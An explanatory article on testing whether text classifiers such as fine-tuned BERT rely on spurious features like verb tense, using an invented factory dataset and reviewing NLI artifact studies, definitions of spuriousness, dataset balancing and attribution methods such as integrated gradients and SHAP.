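# Testing whether a text classifier relies on spurious features such as verb tense

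## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on verb tense?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online forums use them to flag abusive comments. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They collect example texts, label each one with its correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels.

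Training a text classifier favours any property of the wording that correlates with the correct label, even if that property has little to do with the intended task. Verb tense can be one such property. A classifier relies on tense if changing only the tense of a text would change the classifier's output. High accuracy does not show whether a classifier relies on tense, because classifiers that use different features can be equally accurate.

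### From words to a score

A classifier works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. A neural network then transforms these lists layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are called the model's internal activations.

Much of the research on shortcuts uses BERT, a language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Its smaller version has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers per token. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the last layer's 768 numbers for that marker serve as a summary of the text. An output layer multiplies the summary by a table of weights to give one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result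 by the sum of the results. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. If one logit is 2 higher than the other, its class gets a probability of about 88%.

BERT learns most of its parameters before it is trained on any labelled examples. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues ran it over about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the originals. Developers then fine-tune the model by adding an output layer and continuing to train all the parameters on labelled texts for their task. Favouring "failed" over "fails" helps a model fill the gap in "The pump ___ last night", so a pre-trained model probably carries information about tense into every later task, whether or not the task needs it.

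Fine-tuned models of this type are old by the field's standards, but they are still used. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared them with large language models given the task in a prompt. The fine-tuned models performed about as well or better, with cost and delay one to two orders of magnitude lower.

### How English marks tense

Bernard Comrie defines tense as "grammaticalised expression of location in time", which LibreTexts' *Tense relates Topic Time to the Time of Utterance* quotes as the standard definition. English regularly marks the past with the ending *-ed* ("fail", "failed"). About 200 verbs are irregular ("break", "broke"), and a few of those do not change at all ("shut", "shut"). Auxiliary verbs can also carry the tense, as in "was leaking" or "did not close". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014), English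 distinguishes past from non-past but not future from non-future, and many linguists do not count "will" as a pure tense because it can also express willingness.

Aspect is how a sentence presents the course of a situation, for example as ongoing or as a whole. "The valve was leaking" and "The valve leaked" are both in the past tense but differ in aspect.

No single token marks the past tense, so a classifier that relies on tense has to combine several clues, some of them misleading. "Replace the damaged seal" contains an *-ed* form but no past-tense verb. In "The pump that failed last week is running", "failed" is a true past tense, but the main verb is in the present. A classifier that responds to *-ed* anywhere in the text will often agree with one that responds to the tense of the main verb, but they will disagree on sentences like these.

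### An example with 1,000 messages

Suppose a factory wants to sort messages from its staff into incident reports and safety instructions, and has labelled 1,000 of them as training data. The main verbs in these messages are distributed as follows.

| Main verb | Incident reports | Safety instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not past | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

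Reports make up 90% of the past-tense messages. A program that used only tense, filing past-tense messages as reports and the rest as instructions, would be right 900 times out of 1,000. It would misfile "The valve is leaking" as an instruction because that report is in the present tense. It would also misfile "The inspector asked everyone to keep the hatch shut" as a report, though it conveys an instruction.

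People tend to use the present tense for problems that are still going on, so the 50 reports that the rule misses probably include the most urgent ones. The rule's 90% accuracy also depends on when staff write their reports. If the factory introduced a phone app and staff began to write half of their reports while the incident was happening, the rule would catch only half of the reports and its accuracy would drop to 70%. Testing on the old messages would not reveal this risk.

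*Development of email classifier in Brazilian Portuguese using feature selection* (2019) describes a system that classifies incoming emails so that it can answer them automatically. Reducing every word to its dictionary form made the classifier worse, and the paper attributes this to the loss of verb tense. The experiment does not isolate tense, since the same step also removes plural endings and other inflections.

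### How such correlations get into a dataset

The correlation in the factory arises because people report incidents after the fact and write instructions for later occasions. The way the factory gathers its messages could also strengthen it. If reports came in through a form headed "What happened?", most people would answer in the past tense, even about a valve that was still leaking.

The best-known case of data collection leaving such traces comes from natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), researchers showed paid online workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one per label. A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same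 approach with premises from more varied sources.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task hardly makes sense without the premise, since nobody can say whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true if they don't know what the pets are doing. The classifier still labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

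The clues came from the workers' habits. A quick way to write a sentence that must be true is to make the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a sentence that might be true, workers added a purpose or a detail, and for a false one they added a negation or wrote that somebody was asleep. The instructions may have encouraged this. In their worked example, the premise described two dogs running through a field and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the words most typical of entailment. Length was also a clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses had nine or more tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. No single word accounted for most of the effect, because even the most indicative words were fairly rare.

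Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, they beat the score from always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the hypotheses. Labels can also be predicted from hypotheses written by language models. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three language models. A BERT classifier that received only the hypotheses reached 86–96% on the resulting data, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

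### Four separate questions

The suspicion that a classifier "goes by tense" conflates four questions: whether tense correlates with the label in the data, whether the model's activations encode tense, whether the model uses it, and whether that use is legitimate. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

Correlation is a matter of counting, and takes no model at all. In the factory data the odds that a past-tense message is a report are 9 to 1, and for the other messages they are 1 to 9. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 81, where 1 would mean no association. That is a very strong correlation. Yet if the factory reduced every word to its dictionary form before training, "failed" and "fails" would both reach the classifier as "fail", and there would be little tense left for the model to encode. (Words like "yesterday" would still hint at it.)

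A classifier encodes tense if its activations carry that information, so that a second, small classifier (a probe) can recover it. A fine-tuned BERT very likely encodes the tense of the factory's messages, if only because of its pre-training, but its output could still depend on something else. Most of the instructions probably contain "must" or "always", or open with a bare verb, as in "Close the valve". A model that relied on those clues might give "The pump failed" and "The pump fails" the same score even though its activations differed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained NLI models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose a label. Probes still recovered tense about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

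The dispute over the NLI findings was about whether a model uses what it encodes. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three NLI models on full sentence pairs and split the test examples by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had classified them correctly. On SNLI, the best of the three models scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. The scores don't fully support this conclusion, because examples that a simple word-based classifier gets wrong may be harder for any model, including one that takes full account of the premise.

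Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the claim more directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI examples that a simple model could solve and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied on the hypothesis would have given the same answer as before. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, gave the new correct answer in 76–90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) swapped in premises from unrelated examples across ten datasets and found that reliance on a partial input depends mainly on the dataset.

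The answer can also differ between two models with the same training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, picked ten surface patterns that correlate with a label in MultiNLI, had a language model remove each pattern from example sentences, and measured how far the classifier's probability for that label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither model met the test's criterion for relying on it. The factory's 81 is therefore a good reason to test a model for reliance on tense, but it doesn't show that the model relies on tense.

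A model that uses a feature may be wrong to do so. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) rewrote short texts so that formal wording became more common with each successive emotion label, although formality has no bearing on the emotion a text expresses. BERT labelled 89.1% of the test texts correctly when they followed this pattern and 30.2% when the pattern was reversed. Formality, like tense, is spread across the wording of a text rather than confined to one word.

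Other features are relevant to the task itself. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast the title "Titanic" in a film review with the word "not". The title may correlate with praise because of how the reviews were collected, but replacing it with another title does not change the review's sentiment. Removing "not" can reverse the sentiment, so a careful human reader depends on it too. Tense can be either kind of feature. *Classifying Dominant Temporal Orientation without Pretrained Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a sentence is mainly about the past, the present or the future. Its most important feature was the past-tense tag, with a score of 1.66 against 0.75 for the next feature. Relying on tense would not count as a shortcut here, even though English tense forms do not always match the time they refer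 to.

For the factory, the answer depends on what the label "incident report" means. If it covers any message saying that something has gone wrong, a model that classifies "The valve is leaking" as an instruction because of its tense has made an error. If the factory only wants a log of incidents that are already over, the model is right to use the past tense as evidence, and whoever labelled the message about the valve as a report may have made the mistake.

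## When is a correlation with tense spurious, and when does it reflect a rule of the language?

Statisticians call a correlation between two things spurious if neither causes the other. It may be a coincidence, or some third thing may cause both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tides and brightness is spurious by definition but reliable enough for making predictions. The link between the past tense and incident reports may be similar. When a fault is over, staff have a reason to write a report and to write it in the past tense.

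Machine learning researchers seldom use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that defined them causally. They found 126 papers that called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data, 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, 80 because it does harm, and 53 because a human would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. In 2021 and 2022, several researchers proposed more exact definitions for language data, and whether a feature like tense counts as spurious depends on which definition is used.

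### Competency problems

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no feature alone gives any information about the label. With two labels, each has a probability of 0.5 whichever feature is present. If the data for such a task depart from 0.5, the paper counts the correlation as spurious, however sensible it looks.

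Their argument starts from the fact that a sentence's meaning depends on how its words combine. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a reviewer can also write "hardly amazing" or use the word sarcastically, and a competent speaker takes that context into account. A model that treats "amazing" as praise has therefore learned how reviewers usually use the word, rather than how English builds meaning out of words. The same argument applies to tense. "The pump failed", "If the pump failed, the alarm would sound" and "Nobody said that the pump failed" all contain the same past-tense form, but only the first reports a failure.

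Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews, but they object to it when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language.

To describe how such correlations arise, they imagine a person who draws examples from a balanced pool. Whenever an example combines a certain feature with the less expected label, the person rejects it with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples with that feature, the expected label has a probability of 1/(2 − *r*). The factory's 90% corresponds to an *r* of 8/9, as if somebody had started with 450 past-tense reports and 450 past-tense instructions and thrown away 400 of the instructions. Collecting more messages in the same way would not help, because the share would stay at 90%.

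The paper also supplies a test for departures from the competency assumption. If *n* texts have the feature, *p̂* is the share of them with a given label, and *p₀* is the share expected under the assumption, the test statistic is

*z* = (*p̂* − *p₀*) / √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n*)

The factory has 500 past-tense messages, of which 90% are reports, where the assumption predicts 50%. This gives

*z* = (0.9 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 500) ≈ 17.9

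The observed share lies almost 18 standard errors above the expected one. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI and allowed for the number of tests by setting a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5. At that threshold, 500 past-tense messages would fail the test if 62% of them were reports. With 50,000 such messages, 52% would be enough. A high *z* is therefore strong evidence that a correlation exists, but the correlation may be weak.

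Nearly every large dataset contains correlations that the test can detect. In SNLI, the highest *z* for the neutral label belonged to the common words "for" and "to", which earlier studies had passed over because each shifts the odds only slightly. Models learn these weak correlations too. When Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, words with a high *z* for a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-*z* words. They acknowledge, however, that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

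The definition is hard to apply to tense because it covers only "simple" features. Gardner and colleagues mostly use single words as these features and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The tense of the main verb is not a single word, and finding it takes some grammatical analysis, so it is debatable whether it counts as a simple feature.

The researchers also examined phrases that can belong either to a verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". When the verb was "have" and the preposition was "of", the phrase nearly always belonged to the noun, as in "have a cup of tea". The paper does not count this as an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. The formula for *z* does not account for this, so the researchers needed their knowledge of English to see that the correlation came from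 grammar.

### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the competency view conflates two properties. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the odds of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone would not change the correct label. Counting is enough to check informativeness, but invariance concerns the effect of a hypothetical edit, so checking it requires a causal model of how texts get their labels.

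Eisenstein shows with an invented language that either property can occur without the other. Every review in it has a dish, a linking verb and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious". The verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the dish has no effect on it. A small grammar generates the reviews, choosing the dish and the sentiment with these probabilities:

| Dish | Positive review | Negative review |
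|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0, the dish and the sentiment are unrelated. If α is 0.8, the probabilities are 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, the same proportions as in the factory's table of tenses. In 1,000 such reviews, "pizza" would have the same *z* of 17.9 as the past tense. The word is therefore informative, although the label is invariant to it, since "The sushi was delicious" is just as positive as "The pizza was delicious".

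The opposite case involves negation. Suppose that these four kinds of review are equally common:

| Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | Positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | Negative |
| The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing | Positive |

Half of the reviews with "wasn't" are positive and half are negative, so its *z* is 0, and the same is true of "delicious". But exchanging "was" and "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every review in the table. Both words matter to the label, but counting each word separately would not reveal this.

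Real reviewers don't use "was" and "wasn't" equally often. If they write "was" in 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones, "wasn't" is still uninformative, but 90% of the reviews with "delicious" are now positive. This correlation arises because people tend to say things directly, not because the data was collected carelessly. Every word is uninformative only when the balance is exact, and each rule added to the grammar makes that less likely. Eisenstein concludes that almost every feature of real text will correlate with the label, so someone who knows the task has to pick out the harmful correlations. He would start with features that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label.

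He singles out these correlations because they are the most likely to fail on new data. They depend on how often people say something, which varies from one setting to another, whereas basic facts about the language are stable. For example, a new group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult.

The factory's correlation combines a stable link with an unstable one. By a rule of English, a simple past verb in a main clause normally places a situation before the moment of writing, and this would also be true in messages sent from the new phone app. The habit of writing reports after the incident, however, would change with the app. The 90% figure depends on both links, and counting tenses and labels cannot separate them.

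### Is tense more like "Titanic" or like "not"?

The contrast that Joshi and colleagues draw between the title "Titanic" and the word "not" in film reviews rests on two probabilities, which they take from the theory of causation:

- The probability of necessity concerns texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature were different.
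- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

"Titanic" scores close to zero on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because many reviews that contain it are positive. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, so both words are spurious by this measure, even though they differ in necessity. Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may make every feature of language spurious, since context can nearly always override a single clue.

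Whether tense resembles "Titanic" or "not" depends on what the factory counts as an incident report. If ongoing faults count, "The pump failed" and "The pump is failing" are both reports, so a report doesn't need the past tense, and tense resembles "Titanic". If only finished incidents count, changing "failed" to "is failing" changes the correct label, and tense resembles "not". Even then, the past tense isn't enough to make a sentence a report, because "The inspector asked everyone to keep the hatch shut" is in the past tense and reports no incident.

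Tense may be irrelevant to whether a message is a report but essential to whether it is an instruction. "Operators must close the valve" is an instruction, but "Operators had to close the valve" is not, however the factory defines a report. English imperatives have no past form, so rewriting "Close the valve" in the past tense would also turn a command into a statement.

These differences affect how to test a model. If tense is like "Titanic", changing it should not change the model's output. If it is like "not", a good model's output should change too, so the tester has to keep the tense fixed and vary the rest of the text to see whether the model depends on tense alone. That kind of test is hard to interpret, because the rewritten text contains new features that may also cause errors. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap in NLI, the tendency of an entailed hypothesis to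 repeat the words of its premise. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa scored 93.6% on those from MultiNLI and 56.2% on those from HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on such features. The HANS pairs also required the model to handle constructions such as the passive, which are rare in MultiNLI.

Removing a necessary feature from a model can also make it less accurate. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap, which is usually necessary for entailment, with an irrelevant feature they had planted, a pair of exclamation marks that mostly accompanied the neutral label. They then erased each feature from the model's activations step by step. Erasing the exclamation marks did little harm, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply once word overlap was gone. This is probably because the model uses a necessary feature in combination with others. Without "not", a model can't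 represent "not good". If the factory only wants incidents that are over, a model stripped of tense would similarly struggle to tell "The valve leaked" from "The valve is leaking".

### The limits of balancing a dataset

A simpler remedy is to balance the training data so that tense no longer predicts the label. The factory could keep 50 messages from each cell of its table, but that would discard 800 of its 1,000 examples. It could instead keep them all, weighting each past-tense instruction and present-tense report by 5 and every other message by about 0.56.

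Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a dataset cannot remove every spurious correlation without also removing what the model should learn. They give a four-line training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so the set satisfies the competency condition. A model can still label all four correctly by memorising pairs of words. It may then misjudge "not very good" because it has learned that "very good" is positive.

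The next step would be to balance pairs of words as well, but in this training set the pairs carry all the information. If each pair, such as "very good", were positive as often as negative, there would be nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue more generally that balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text leaves no learnable signal in any dataset. They leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

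They also question whether balancing is desirable. Writers leave out most of what they expect readers to know, so readers rely on defaults. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model trained on a dataset in which half of the recipients are unhappy would not learn this. Tense supports similar defaults. Someone who reads "The seal failed" with no further context is right to assume that a seal actually failed.

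Defaults can also mislead. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film. A RoBERTa sentiment classifier still labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. As alternatives to more balancing, they recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

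In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) weighted the training examples in SNLI to even out the labels for 3,866 words at once. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040. In a sample of two-word sequences, however, the deviation from the overall label distribution rose from 0.059 to 0.122, so the weighting had strengthened some correlations while weakening others. RoBERTa models trained on the weighted data were still more accurate on examples in which a word appeared with its usual label. The result was the same for a dataset of duplicate questions, but in a third dataset, QNLI, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The study reports significance levels for these gaps but not their size, so it shows that the bias persisted but not how much remained.

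Something similar could happen in the factory. Many of its 50 past-tense instructions probably report what somebody said, as in "The inspector asked everyone to keep the hatch shut". If each of the 50 counted five times in training, a model could learn that "asked" and "told" indicate instructions. It would then misclassify "The operator told us that the pump had failed" as an instruction.

Whether balancing works also depends on how the feature, the label and the text are causally related. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, using images with a band of coloured noise that correlated with the answer. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on uncorrelated images from 72% to 88%. In another version, the colour depended jointly on the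 answer and on the factor the researchers balanced. Even after balancing, the model got practically every image wrong in the group it handled worst. A verb form such as "leaked" similarly expresses both the tense and the fault, so balancing tense across the labels would not prevent a model from relying on "leaked" itself.

### Predicting which words are spurious

If people can tell harmful correlations from useful ones, a program might learn to imitate their judgement. Wang and Culotta tried this for individual words in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020). They call a correlation genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. In film reviews, "wonderful" meets this standard but "Spielberg" does not.

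They used four datasets, two of product or film reviews and two of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained a simple classifier on each and picked out the words it weighted most heavily. For every sentence containing such a word, they searched the sentences without it for the one with the most similar surrounding text, then compared the two labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, matched "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. A phrase about Spielberg's direction matched one about the direction of someone named Kevin, and both were positive, which suggests that the name "Spielberg" does not affect the label.

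The average difference in labels estimates a word's effect, but poor matches distort it, so Wang and Culotta combined it with measures of how close the matches were. They used these to train a second classifier to predict whether human annotators would call a word spurious or genuine. Each dataset had between 113 and 264 annotated words. The annotators agreed on 96% of them, so the task was easy for people. Given one spurious and one genuine word at random, the classifier rated the spurious one more likely to be spurious between 66% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would achieve 50%. Classifiers trained on a different dataset for the same task scored 70% to 74%.

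Wang and Culotta then removed the words that looked most spurious and retrained the original classifiers. On reviews where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, performance rose by up to 20 points for films and 30 for books, on a 100-point scale. On reviews where the spurious words pointed to the right label, it fell by about 20 points. Overall performance declined because the second group was larger. Whether this is an improvement depends on which errors matter. The factory might accept some extra mistakes on old incidents to catch the present-tense reports of leaks that are still going on.

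The method would need changes before it could judge tense. It treats "failed" and "fails" as unrelated words, and it would probably call "failed" genuine because replacing it with "ran" turns bad news into good. To isolate tense, the program would have to match "The pump failed" with "The pump fails". The factory has only 50 present-tense reports, so close matches would be scarce, and Wang and Culotta trace many of their program's errors to such a shortage. Software can also suggest which features to examine, but someone still has to decide what counts as genuine.

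### Three tasks in which tense predicts the label

The definitions are easiest to compare on tasks where the role of tense is clear.

In the first task, the factory classifies faults as mechanical or electrical. It takes its mechanical examples from an archive of finished repairs and its electrical examples from a live chat. The archive is mostly in the past tense and the chat mostly in the present, so tense predicts the label even though tense has nothing to do with the kind of fault.

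Classifiers for malicious prompts have this kind of problem in practice, because developers assemble their training data from several datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests for it by removing one dataset at a time and checking whether each feature keeps its weight in the classifier. Some features, such as email formatting, identify the dataset that an example came from. Others occur in every dataset but correlate with the label because of the particular mix of datasets. Tense in the fault classifier would be a feature of the second kind, and the factory could run the same check by adding a third source of messages and then leaving out each source in turn.

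In the second task, the label marks whether a fault actually happened. "The seal failed" describes a real fault, while "The seal may fail" describes a possible one. English grammar makes tense a good but fallible clue here. "If the seal failed, the alarm would sound" contains a past form but doesn't report a fault, and "The seal is leaking" reports a real fault in the present tense.

In the third task, the label is the tense of the main verb itself, as in a grammar exercise. (Other language tasks ask about related properties, such as whether an event has a natural endpoint or which of two events came first.)

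| Source | Mechanical or electrical? | Did the fault happen? | Is the main verb in the past tense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Spurious | Spurious | Not a competency problem |
| Eisenstein | Harmful, because the label is invariant to tense | Acceptable, because the label is sensitive to tense | Acceptable |
| Joshi and colleagues | Irrelevant | Often necessary, not sufficient | Necessary and sufficient |
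| Schwartz and Stanovsky | An accident of the data | A useful default | The signal to be learned |
| Wang and Culotta | Spurious | Genuine | Genuine |

Tense is a spurious feature for sorting mechanical from electrical faults, but a legitimate one in the grammar exercise. Even there, a model could go wrong by relying on the ending *-ed*.

The main disagreement is about using tense to judge whether a fault happened. Gardner and colleagues would point out that a model can score well by following tense without understanding "if" or "may", so a fair test should contain as many past-tense sentences without a fault as with one. Schwartz and Stanovsky would answer that a reader who sees only "The seal failed" should believe it, and that a model trained on artificially balanced sentences would lose this sensible default. The factory can reduce this conflict by balancing only its test data. A balanced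 test would expose a model that ignores "if", while the training data would still reflect how people normally use the past tense.

The strict view still guides some practical work. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) repeated the hypothesis-only test on SNLI with a small model, which got 61.6% of the labels right. The paper argues that a full NLI model scoring between chance and 61.6% probably relies on spurious correlations. This conclusion is too strong if some of the clues in the hypothesis are necessary. For example, a reader who has both the premise and the hypothesis still needs to notice a "not" in the hypothesis.

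Two papers from 2026 define spuriousness by assuming that the task has a "core" feature, the property that should determine the label. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the label beyond the core feature during training but adds none after deployment. Suppose the core feature of an incident report is that something has gone wrong. If that determined the label of every training message, tense could add no information and would not count as spurious, despite its *z* of 17.9. Tense would count as spurious if, for example, annotators had tended to label unclear messages "report" when they contained a past-tense verb, and later messages showed no such pattern.

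Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they propose one that compares pairs of texts. Roughly, tense is a shortcut relative to a message's content if the model separates messages that differ only in tense too readily compared with messages that differ only in content. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model that is right sometimes but not always has a shortcut of this kind. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof counts any two-valued property of a text as a feature, and the model's own output will usually qualify.

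Li and colleagues define a core feature as one that has the same value for two texts exactly when their correct labels are the same. Finding such a feature therefore amounts to knowing the correct label of every possible message. The factory's managers would have to decide, for example, whether they want "The seal failed its test in March, so we replaced it" among the incident reports, since something did go wrong but nobody needs to act. Working out what the sentence implies about the seal's current condition takes knowledge of English, which counting more messages would not provide.

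## How do attribution methods measure the importance of tense?

Once the factory has decided what counts as a report, it can examine how much a classifier depends on tense. Attribution methods do this one message at a time by scoring how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Widely used methods include occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME.

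A small invented model shows how they differ. It uses only three features of a message: a past-tense verb (*P*), a word for damage (*D*) and a past-time adverb such as "yesterday" (*A*). Each is 1 if the message contains it and 0 otherwise. The model's output is the logit for "report" minus the logit for "instruction":

*f* = −1 + 2*P* + *D* + *PA*

The last term means that the adverb counts only alongside a past verb. A message with all three features gets an output of 3, a 95% probability of "report". A message with none gets −1, or 27%. Together the features raise the output by 4, and each method divides this increase among them differently.

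### Five ways to score one message

Occlusion removes one feature, leaves everything else in place, and records how far the output falls:

score of *i* = *f*(full message) − *f*(message without *i*)

Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature alone is removed. Removing the past verb lowers the output from 3 to 0, so tense scores 3. Removing either the damage word or the adverb lowers it to 2, so each of these scores 1. The scores add up to 5, although removing all three features lowers the output by only 4. Occlusion counts the joint effect of the verb and adverb twice, because that effect disappears when either one is removed.

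Gradient times input removes nothing. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others keep their actual values. The method multiplies it by the input itself:

score of *i* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

In a neural network each token is a list of numbers, so software adds up the products across the list. The gradients for *P*, *D* and *A* are 2 + *A*, 1 and *P*, so the scores are again 3, 1 and 1. The method takes very little computation, but its scores are certain to match the change in output only if the model is linear.

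The gradient can also miss a feature altogether. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit for having raised the output. A classifier's probability also flattens near 100%, so a feature that did much to raise it may get a score near zero.

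Integrated gradients, the method they propose instead, averages the gradient along a path. The path starts from a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves all the inputs together in a straight line to their actual values:

score of *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

With a baseline of zeros, every feature in the example has the value α at point α of the path. The gradient for the past verb is then 2 + α, which averages 2.5 over the path, so the verb scores 2.5. The damage word scores 1 and the adverb 0.5, for a total of 4. The scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the example, a property called completeness. At each small step along the path, the change in output is the sum of the changes due to each feature, so adding up the steps gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with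 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output and adding steps if they don't.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to machine learning under the name SHAP. The idea is to add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one raises the output when it joins. For *n* features the formula is

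φᵢ = Σ ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) )

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other features, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. In three of the six possible orders, the past verb comes before the adverb and adds 2. In the other three it comes after the adverb and adds 3, so the verb's Shapley value is 2.5. The damage word always adds 1, and the adverb adds 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Every order leads from the empty message to the full one, so Shapley values also add up to the change in output. Computing them exactly is slow because a message of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates them from a sample.

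LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the complex model with a simple one. It deletes random sets of words from the text, records the output for each version, and fits a weighted sum *g*(*z*) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ*zᵢ*, where *zᵢ* is 1 if the version keeps word *i*. The scores φᵢ are those that minimise

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(*z*) is larger for versions closer to the original text. Suppose LIME used all eight versions of the example with no penalty, and each deletion divided a version's weight by 4. The scores would be 2.8, 1 and 0.8, adding up to 4.6. With equal weights, the scores would match the Shapley values, but the fitted sum for the full message would be 2.75 instead of 3. Lundberg and Lee proved that one set of weights makes this regression return the Shapley values for any model. Those weights are infinite for the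 full and empty versions, which forces the fitted sum to match the model on both.

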